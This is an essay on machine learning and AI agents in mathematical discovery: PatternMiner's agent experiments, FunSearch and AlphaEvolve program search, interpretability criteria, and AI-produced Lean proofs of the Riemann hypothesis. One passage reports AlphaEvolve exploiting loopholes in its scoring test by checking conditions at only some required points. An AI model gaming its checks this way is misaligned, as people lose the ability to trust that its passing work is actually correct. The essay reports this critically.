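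This led the agent to a known theorem, Murnaghan's inequalities, which compare the totals left after removing the largest part from each partition. If the coefficient is not zero, none of the three totals is larger than the other two combined. The agent then tried removing the two largest parts instead, but the partitions 1 + 1 + 1, 2 + 1 and 2 + 1 are a counterexample. Their coefficient is 1, although the totals are 1, 0 and 0.

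### Theorems, rediscoveries and failures

Zeng and colleagues applied PatternMiner to five problems from a survey that the combinatorialist Richard Stanley published in 2000. Four ask what certain whole numbers count, and the fifth asks whether certain coefficients are ever negative. (Character tables list the traces of the matrices that represent permutations, and immanants are relatives of the determinant.)

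| Problem | New theorems | Known results recovered | Refuted ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert structure constants | Limits on a standard test for zeros; an inequality that settled two conjectures from 2026 | Two conditions that force a constant to be zero | A classifier's choice of features could not separate some cases |
| Kronecker coefficients | None | Murnaghan's inequalities; upper bounds for special shapes | Murnaghan's inequalities with two parts removed |
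| Row sums of character tables | A formula and a faster algorithm for some rows | Formulas for one family of rows | A learned way of cancelling negative terms |
| Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials | Restrictions on a failure of invariance at length 13, since overtaken by OpenAI's announced proof | Invariance up to length 12 | Two learned rules for which terms are positive |
| Monomial immanants | No negative coefficients in a new family of cases | None | A shortcut to that theorem |

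The work took 205 sessions and solved none of the five problems in full. Interpreting trained models led mostly to results that were already known, and the new theorems came much more from computation and algebra. For immanants, the only classifier and the theorem concerned different questions. For Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, the two best learned rules each got 30 of 33 training terms right, but both failed on the pair of terms held back for testing. For row sums, the learned method was meant to match each negative term with a different positive one. On 17 test terms it produced five clashes, while random scoring typically produced four.

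The Schubert study comes closest to deriving a new theorem from a trained model. Each permutation has one Schubert polynomial, and the product of any two is a sum of Schubert polynomials. The structure constant for permutations u, v and w is the number of times the polynomial for w appears in the product of those for u and v. For example, the polynomial for 213 is x₁ and the one for 312 is x₁², so the constant for 213, 213 and 312 is 1.

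These constants also count flags, which are nested sequences of subspaces, such as a point on a line in a plane. One way to show that a constant is zero is to keep only some dimensions of the flag and find that the conditions on them already conflict. The agent looked for zeros that its existing tests missed, and found some that required keeping five dimensions, then six, then seven. It kept collecting larger examples until Zeng and colleagues redirected it towards a construction for every size. It then proved that, for every n from 5 up, this kind of test misses some zeros for permutations of n objects unless it keeps all n − 3 relevant dimensions. The agent supplied the construction and proof, but people saw the need for a general statement.

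### Two agents and one trained network

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether looking inside a network helps an agent write a better rule than seeing only its answers. The task was to choose two neighbouring values, j and j + 1, to swap in v so that the structure constant for u, the new v and w is positive. The only candidates are pairs that appear in v in the wrong order. Under the experiment's conditions, one of PatternMiner's theorems guarantees that at least one candidate works.

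Let u be 1 3 8 2 6 4 7 5 9 10 and v be 1 6 2 3 7 5 8 4 9 10. In v, 5 comes before 4 and 6 comes before 5, so there are two candidate swaps. The right choice depends on w:

| w | Constant after swapping 4 and 5 | Constant after swapping 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 10 5 2 6 4 8 3 7 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 10 5 1 6 4 7 3 8 9 | 1 | 0 |

The values 4, 5 and 6 are in the same places in both versions of w. A rule that uses only the positions of those values in w will therefore get one of the two cases wrong. The trained network gets both right, and activation patching indicates that it relies partly on the positions of other values.

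This network was a transformer with 96 attention heads, the units that move information between positions. After training on about 18 million examples, it chose a valid swap for 99.8% of inputs in a separate test. For the experiment, Zeng and colleagues paired examples like the two above, which have the same u and v but different versions of w, so that no swap works for both. A rule that ignores w gets at least one example wrong in every pair, and choosing among the candidates at random gets both right in at most a quarter of pairs on average.

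Two agents, both running the language model GPT-6.1 Sol, had 60 minutes each to write a rule. They had the same tools and the network's outputs on the same 320 pairs. One agent also received the results of swapping attention heads. For each head, these recorded how the network's prediction changed when the head's output on one example replaced its output on the other. Zeng and colleagues then tested both rules on 249 new pairs, whose u and v came from different families:

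| Result | Network's outputs only | Outputs and head swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Single inputs with a valid swap | 423 of 498 | 457 of 498 |
| Pairs with both swaps valid | 174 of 249 | 214 of 249 |
| Success on pairs, with each family counted equally | 70.8% | 80.3% |

Both rules succeeded on 168 of the 249 pairs. The rule from the agent with head-swap results succeeded on another 46, and the other rule on a different six. The first rule is clearly better on this test, but the pairs belong to only 22 families, and counting each family equally reduces its lead from 16 percentage points to 9.5. Much of the lead therefore comes from the larger families.

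It is less clear that the head swaps caused the improvement. Each condition had only one session, on one problem, and the same agent might write a better or worse rule if it started again. Both rules used known inequalities on the exponents in Schubert polynomials. The better one also used descent cycling, an established technique that relates structure constants to one another, and broke ties by counting how many inequalities held with equality. The agent may have chosen these additions because of something in the head-swap results, or it may have thought of a technique that the other agent missed. Giving some sessions scrambled head-swap results would help separate these explanations.

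The agents also had to pick the most influential of 19 sets of four heads. The agent with the head-swap results added up the effects of the individual heads and picked the best set. The other agent had no information that could distinguish the sets, so it took the first on the list, which happened to rank second. This part of the experiment shows only that an agent chooses heads better when it has measurements of them.

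Zeng and colleagues scored the rules on whether their swaps were valid, so neither rule has to resemble the network's own procedure. The experiment therefore measures whether the internal evidence was useful, not whether the agent's explanation was faithful. The network succeeded on 248 of the 249 pairs, so it distinguishes many cases that the better rule gets wrong.

### A null result and unequal comparisons

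Another attempt to interpret a Schubert network, using a sparse autoencoder, produced no benefit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept. Zeng and colleagues tested 1,024 such features, and the one that best identified zero structure constants had an AUROC of 0.9854. The best of 1,024 random weighted sums of the same activity scored 0.9855.

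The random sums also used the trained network's activity, so this result does not show that training was unnecessary. The network had learned to predict the same label, which could apparently be read easily from many directions in its activity. A high AUROC was therefore not evidence that the autoencoder had isolated a mathematical concept. Some of its features might still correspond to concepts, but the comparison did not test for that.

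Zeng and colleagues also compared PatternMiner with agents that had no workflow and trained no models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol each had one 15-minute attempt at each problem, without online access. They often found formulas for special cases, and separate AI reviewers accepted the arguments for 53 of their 66 claims. PatternMiner tended to produce more general statements, but it had far more time, access to the literature and occasional human guidance. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would need equal computing budgets.

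A smaller comparison on Schubert constants was better matched. Two agents had the same data and tools, one hour, and a limit of 50,000 queries, but only one was told to train and use a small model. Both found equally difficult zeros for permutations of seven, eight and nine objects. The agent with the model needed 78, 784 and 2,953 queries to reach them, while the other needed 438, 7,112 and 18,591. Each condition again had only one session, and Zeng and colleagues chose the measure after seeing early progress. Even if the advantage is real, it may come from using the model's predictions to guide the search, which does not require interpreting the model.

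### Searching for programs instead

Another approach searches for the rule as computer code instead of extracting it from a network. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which does this. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, such that no three lists add up to zero modulo 3 in every position. The collection of all lists that use only 0 and 1 meets this condition for every n, and it contains 256 lists for n = 8.

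In FunSearch, a language model writes a function that assigns a priority to every list. A fixed program goes through the lists in order of priority and keeps each one that does not break the rule. The function's score is the number of lists kept. FunSearch puts high-scoring functions back into the prompt and instructs the model to write a better one. It repeated this about a million times and found a cap set of 512 lists for n = 8, larger than any found before.

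The researchers could then read the function. It gave weight to whether a list had the same digit at equal distances from its two ends, and they simplified the code to obtain an explicit construction. In a related problem, the code treated twelve positions as four groups of three. The solution had a matching symmetry, and searching only for solutions with that symmetry led to further improvements. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), researchers who worked on FunSearch recall learning from its programs in this way.

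Code can also expose an artefact that would be hard to notice in a network. Chau and colleagues asked language models to write programs that predict whether a Schubert structure constant is zero. After one round of 100 programs, some scored 100% on the test set. Their code showed why. A structure constant can be nonzero only if the length of w (its number of out-of-order pairs) equals the lengths of u and v combined, so the three lengths add up to an even number. Chau and colleagues had produced their zeros by swapping two entries in one permutation of a nonzero example, which always makes the total odd. The programs checked whether the total was even. (The paper prints the condition the other way round.)

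The language models had an advantage over a network trained from scratch because they had already learned about permutation length, which was not mentioned in the prompt or the data. Chau and colleagues have since corrected the dataset.

Explicit code can still be hard to understand. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve is a successor to FunSearch that can rewrite hundreds of lines at a time. In search mode, its programs look for a good example of one particular size. The researchers found these programs hard to interpret, although they could still study the examples. In generaliser mode, a program has to work for many sizes, which favours a general rule. The researchers had more success with readable programs when they showed AlphaEvolve solutions only for small sizes.

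The generaliser mode produced new Kakeya sets, which are sets that contain a line in every direction. These sets lie in spaces where each coordinate is a remainder modulo a prime p. In three dimensions, one construction uses at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points whenever p is one more than a multiple of 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Another AI system, Deep Think, derived and proved formulas for the sizes of such sets, and a third, AlphaProof, turned one proof into a form that a computer could check. The proofs in four dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

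Williamson (2026) describes a harder case in *AI and humanity's long conversation*. AlphaEvolve was searching for large hypercubes in a graph that joins two permutations when a single swap turns one into the other. Overnight it found a program that seemed to work for any number n of objects, but nobody understood why. Mathematicians took several days to "decompile" the code into a construction they could explain. They then showed that the dimension of its hypercubes grows like n log n, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

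Program search also depends on a good scoring test. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the test, for instance when it checked a condition at only some of the points where the condition had to hold. A program that does this is like a classifier that uses a dataset artefact. It may be easier to catch because people can read the program, but someone still has to inspect it.

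### What a trained network can still add

The case for skipping the small network has strengthened as language models have improved. Williamson lists several major problems that AI systems settled in the summer of 2026, including the cycle double cover conjecture and the existence of non-sofic groups. Language models can also write candidate rules directly as code, drawing on concepts from the literature. In PatternMiner's results, the new theorems depended more on these abilities than on interpreting trained models.

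One reason to keep the network is that it may help mathematicians choose what to prove. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, expects proofs to go from scarce to abundant, and Zeng and colleagues argue that good conjectures will then be in short supply. A network can reveal that a pattern exists before anyone can state it. It may also respond to a feature that has no name in the literature, whereas both agents in the Schubert experiment wrote rules from established techniques. In earlier work on Bruhat intervals, attribution pointed people to extreme swaps, a feature they had not supplied and had not expected to be important. PatternMiner has not yet produced a comparable example.

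A second argument concerns understanding. Tao proposes that a proof should count as incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even when a computer has verified it. Williamson likewise argues that proof and understanding have been diverging for 50 years and that mathematicians should reward understanding more. These are good reasons to want explanations, but they do not by themselves justify training another network and interpreting that as well, because what needs explaining may be a long proof or an evolved program.

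Which side is right depends partly on whether a network's internals help agents find rules they would miss with only the examples. Zeng and colleagues have not compared PatternMiner with FunSearch or AlphaEvolve, but their experiment with two agents comes close to testing this. The network was right about both members of 316 of the 320 pairs the agents studied, so its chosen swaps were almost as good as computed answers. The agent that saw only outputs was therefore in nearly the same position as one with correct examples and no network. Repeating the experiment many more times, on several problems, would show whether the 40-pair advantage was typical.

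## What an interpretation would have to show

In their experiment with two agents, Zeng and colleagues tested whether the agents' rules chose valid swaps, not whether the rules described the network. Explaining a trained network is a separate aim from explaining the mathematics behind its labels, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at both.

### Two aims

An explanation of a network describes how it gets from inputs to labels, while an explanation of the mathematics gives a true statement about the objects and a reason it is true. If the network makes mistakes, no rule can both describe it completely and be correct. For example, if a classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs, a rule that always agrees with it is wrong on the same 5%.

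Either aim can succeed without the other. Researchers worked out that small transformers add modulo a prime by combining angles, but learned nothing new about addition. Murmurations are new mathematics, but they do not explain how a trained rank classifier works. *Murmurations*, the discoverers' 2026 account, reports that saliency curves and convolutional filters mostly detect the older Mestre–Nagao sums. Huang and colleagues proved that their algorithm for the zeta map is correct, although the transformer that suggested it may compute the map differently.

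Seven requirements cover the two aims between them:

| Requirement | Aim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A person can state the rule without the model | Both | Give the statement to someone who has never seen the network and compare the labels |
| The rule holds outside the training range | Mathematics | Compute labels for larger objects and for families chosen to break the rule |
| The explanation predicts the model's errors as well as its successes | Network | List the expected failures before running the network |
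| Interventions confirm that the model uses the rule | Network | Change the internal activity where rival explanations predict different outputs |
| The rule adds something to known theorems and simple baselines | Mathematics | Search the literature, and score the simplest known rule on the same examples |
| Someone can prove or refute it | Mathematics | Find a proof or a counterexample |
| It comes with a reason why the result holds | Mathematics | Use the reason to settle a new case |

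### Stating the rule without the model

This requirement is hard to apply because a trained network is also a formula. Huang and colleagues could have presented all 339,716 parameters of their transformer, with instructions for combining them, as an explicit rule. To exclude this, the requirement needs a limit on a rule's length or on the operations it may use, and any limit is partly a matter of taste. One possible measure, from work on compact proofs, is how much computation an explanation saves in proving that the network is accurate. Banning fitted models would exclude too much, because the few weights of the flat-braid classifier already amount to the rule in the theorem.

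A short formula can also depend on the model's data through its constants, which is less obvious. Anyone can apply the formula for a knot's volume, but its constants came from fitting a curve, and nobody has derived them from the geometry of knots.

*Murmurations* argues that if Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer had never made their conjecture, logistic regression on the a_p would probably have uncovered it, because the learned weights closely approximate the weighted sum that the conjecture describes. This is plausible for the general shape of the weights. But a simpler formula, 1/√p, closely follows the Mestre–Nagao weights (log p)/p, so someone reading the fitted weights would still have had to guess the logarithm, probably with help from theory.

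### Matching the network, including its mistakes

Overall agreement can overstate how well a rule describes a network. If a network is 95% accurate, the correct mathematical rule agrees with it on 95% of inputs but predicts none of its errors. In a stricter test, the researcher predicts the errors before running the network on new inputs, writing down which ones it will get wrong and, if there are more than two possible answers, which wrong answer it will give. Charton's account of the base-10 model for greatest common divisors predicts such errors, for example that the model will answer 4 for pairs whose greatest common divisor is 12.

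Some errors, however, are accidents of training. Two equally accurate networks with different random starting points may fail on different inputs, and no short rule will predict those failures, so it would be unreasonable to reject an explanation for missing them. A fairer standard is to train several networks and require the explanation to predict the errors they share. Most errors in the Collatz experiments were shared, and even networks given numbers in different bases failed on much the same inputs.

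Two procedures that always give the same answers also make the same errors, so a researcher can tell them apart only with an intervention that would affect them differently. The clock and the pizza, the two procedures for modular addition, allow such a test. Modulo 7, both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 equal 1. Suppose a researcher records the part of the network's activity that belongs to frequency 1 while the network adds 2 and 6, then inserts the recording while the network adds 3 and 5. If the network uses the clock, the right answer's score should stay the same, because the clock's scores depend only on the sum. If it uses the pizza, that frequency's contribution to the right answer should fall from 0.62 to 0.22.

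Even a well-chosen intervention tests only the explanations that somebody has thought of. An unchanged score would count against the pizza, but it would not rule out the clock or any other procedure whose scores depend only on the sum. An intervention may also put the network into a state that no real input produces, where the network may behave differently than it normally does. These are good reasons to combine interventions with a test on errors, which uses only real inputs.

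### Testing the rule as mathematics

An explanation of a network may apply only within the training range, since many networks stop working outside it. A mathematical rule has to hold for every object it covers. Testing a proposed rule on larger objects helps, but some patterns hold for many cases before they fail.

*Murmurations* describes a classic case. Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that primes leaving a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to be ahead of those leaving a remainder of 1. Of the 24 odd primes below 100, for example, 13 leave remainder 3 and 11 leave remainder 1. Counting upwards, remainder 1 first takes the lead at 26,861. It then loses the lead and does not regain it until 616,841, though it goes on to regain it infinitely often. Someone who found the pattern in primes below 10,000 and tested it on primes up to 25,000 would have concluded that remainder 1 never leads.

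Testing on larger examples is also not enough if the exceptions are rare. Davies and colleagues refuted their first bound on knot signatures with heavily twisted knots, which random samples seldom contain. The test data should therefore include families constructed to break the rule.

If the rule survives, the next step is to find out whether it is new. *AI-assisted Theoretical Discovery* (Yang-Hui He, 2026) presents results from earlier experiments that show why simple baselines matter here. Classifiers received a row of 100 zeros and ones that recorded which of 100 consecutive odd numbers were prime, and had to predict whether the next odd number was prime. On balanced data they reached a Matthews correlation of 0.6, where 0 is no better than guessing. This score alone does not establish that there is a hidden pattern in the primes.

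Sieving by a few small primes is enough to explain the classifiers' performance. Every third odd number is a multiple of 3 and every fifth is a multiple of 5, so these positions contain no primes except 3 and 5 themselves. A classifier can find these positions and work out whether the next number falls on one. For odd numbers below 100,000, the rule "prime unless 3 or 5 divides it" has a Matthews correlation of 0.64 on balanced data, and adding 7 raises it to 0.71. No such sieve is available for predicting whether a number has an even or odd number of prime factors, and on that task the classifiers' correlation was 0.001.

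Matching a baseline removes a reason to believe that a classifier has found something new, but it does not prove that the classifier uses the baseline. A classifier can also be tested on objects for which the known shortcut does not help, as Olivares-Sánchez and colleagues propose with knots that share an invariant. Davis's criticism of the knot signature project adds a comparison with what ordinary statistics would have found in the same data.

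A literature search can show that the searchers did not find a result, but it cannot establish that the result is new. The researchers who classified quivers discovered that their criterion was already in print. In *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) write that most AI-generated conjectures are trivial, already known or false, and that human experts decide which to pursue.

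An interpretation can be worth taking seriously before it is proved. Murmurations of elliptic curves ordered by conductor, for example, remain unproved but have led to many theorems about related objects. An interpretation should still be precise enough for a proof or a counterexample to settle it. Some well-known machine learning results do not meet this condition. *Murmurations* includes among them Yang-Hui He's first experiments on Calabi-Yau manifolds and the classifier for simple groups, because the patterns they found are difficult to turn into a precise conjecture.

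### The Birch test

Yang-Hui He and several other mathematicians and physicists proposed a shorter list of requirements, half-jokingly, after a talk by the number theorist Bryan Birch. To pass the Birch test, a result must be automatic, meaning that AI generated it. It must be interpretable, meaning concrete enough to be a conjecture. And it must be non-trivial, so that mathematicians want to work on it. Yang-Hui He names four results that come closest:

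| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The relation between knot invariants that attribution suggested | Fails on non-triviality |
| Murmurations | Fails on automaticity |
| Singularities that Wang and colleagues found at DeepMind in 2025 | Fails on automaticity |
| Solutions to two of Paul Erdős's problems by Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic | Automatic, interpretable and almost non-trivial, but the system did not raise a conjecture itself |

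The test concerns only the mathematical aim. A conjecture could pass without a proof or a reason, even if nobody knew how the model that suggested it worked. Automaticity serves neither aim, since a theorem is just as true and illuminating if people did most of the work, but it matters for deciding how much credit the AI deserves. On that question, the verdict on murmurations is fair, because people chose how to represent the curves and what to average. It is also a strict verdict on a discovery that Yang-Hui He helped make.

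The verdict on knots is harder to defend. The slides give no reason for it, but *Murmurations* contrasts murmurations with results, including those of Davies and colleagues, that people could check or prove fairly quickly. The time a proof takes is a poor measure of whether a result is trivial. The knot theorem connects two kinds of invariant that had few known connections, and the mathematicians gave up two plausible conjectures before reaching their results. As AI systems get better at proving theorems, fewer important results will pass a test that counts a quick proof against them.

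A program can generate conjectures without the kind of AI that needs interpreting. Yang-Hui He notes that Graffiti, a program from the 1980s, produced conjectures about graphs from tables of data. Burtsev and colleagues add that some of the patterns it found later proved useful in chemistry.

### A proof that nobody can yet explain

A rule can be proved and still leave people wondering why it is true. In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish two senses of proof. In the logical sense, a proof is a chain of deductions that a machine can check without understanding the argument. In the intelligible sense, it consists of ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to each other, connect with what they already know and use to make further progress. They argue that a real solution must be a proof in both senses.

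Logical completeness and understanding used to go together, they explain, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. When one was missing, it was often logical completeness. Their example is the geometrization theorem that William Thurston announced for a class of three-dimensional spaces. Jaffe and Quinn argued in 1993 that a great insight with incomplete proofs, like this one, could obstruct other mathematicians instead of inspiring them.

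The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 has the opposite problem. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some simple exceptions, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. It determines how closely the primes follow their expected distribution. Alpöge and Claude's proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release, on four grounds:

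1. Experts had already checked that the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, is the one mathematicians mean.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several independent programs checked the deductions. Two of these programs come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

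These checks establish that the theorem is true, but none of them requires anyone to know why it is true. The announcement came without a readable paper. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages and later said the figure was a joke. Landymore gives the actual length as 60,000 pages.

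Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted proofs by how far mathematicians have digested them. Two show that solutions of the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. The third proves the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The Euler proof is readable. The Navier–Stokes proof has a clear strategy but needs proper writing up. The Riemann proof comes last because it existed only in the proof assistant Lean. All three have a version in Lean, so the ranking does not reflect how certain they are.

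### Making the proof intelligible

Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, had simplified the Riemann proof into two versions. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original, while the one they call the readable edition has about 300,000, roughly four times as many. The shortest correct statement may not be the easiest to understand, which is a reason for caution about methods such as symbolic regression that prefer the shortest formula.

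Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical language, none of which it proves outright. The guide is a far weaker proof than the Lean code, but it may already be a more useful explanation, because a number theorist can read it and see what remains to be understood.

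Another guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three steps:

1. Results from several areas of number theory give an upper bound on certain sums over primes. For arbitrarily large values of Y, the bound holds at every point between Y and Y^(3/2).
2. A zero to the right of the critical line, where the hypothesis places the zeros, would contradict this bound.
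3. A symmetry of the function then excludes zeros to the left of the line as well.

The guide describes the second and third steps as well understood, and a computer has checked them separately, with the bound as an assumption. The first step is therefore the main one that still needs explaining. Researchers try to divide networks into components in a similar way, but a proof is easier to divide. If one part of a proof is assumed, a computer can still check that the rest follows, whereas removing part of a network may change what the other parts do.

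A readable account of a proof, like an explanation of a network, can be unfaithful to it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations along with a written one. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written argument. The successful computer check therefore gave no assurance that the written argument was correct.

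### What counts as a reason

Mathematicians have long valued proofs for more than certainty. Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians should judge their work by whether it "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a now common view among mathematicians that proofs served as a proxy for understanding and become a less useful one when machines can produce them without understanding. Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much like the credit given for proving an open problem.

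Tao places verification second in a sequence of five stages. A proof must exist, be verified, be explained clearly, be digested and accepted by other mathematicians, and finally become part of the field's standard theory. The last stage is the slowest, and Tao considers it the most valuable. Tao also warns that AI-written proofs can be so polished that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, whereas a human author's extra care around a difficult lemma shows readers where to slow down. An AI agent's fluent account of a classifier could mislead readers in the same way.

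"A reason why the result holds" is arguably too vague to be a requirement. Philosophers do not agree on what mathematical understanding is, so nobody can say for certain that an interpretation provides it. An article in Boston Review lists several recent proposals: reconstructing the plan behind a proof, having the abilities needed to reason successfully, or having a relation to a piece of mathematics that typically involves unification, abstraction and visualisation.

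A researcher can still test for some of the abilities these proposals share. Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. A more demanding test is to apply the reason to a question that played no part in finding it. Coates, Kasprzyk and Veneziale's theorem on Fano varieties passes this test because it also explained why their classifier had worked so well. The formula for a knot's volume does not pass yet, because nobody can use it to derive the reason 135° should be a good angle.
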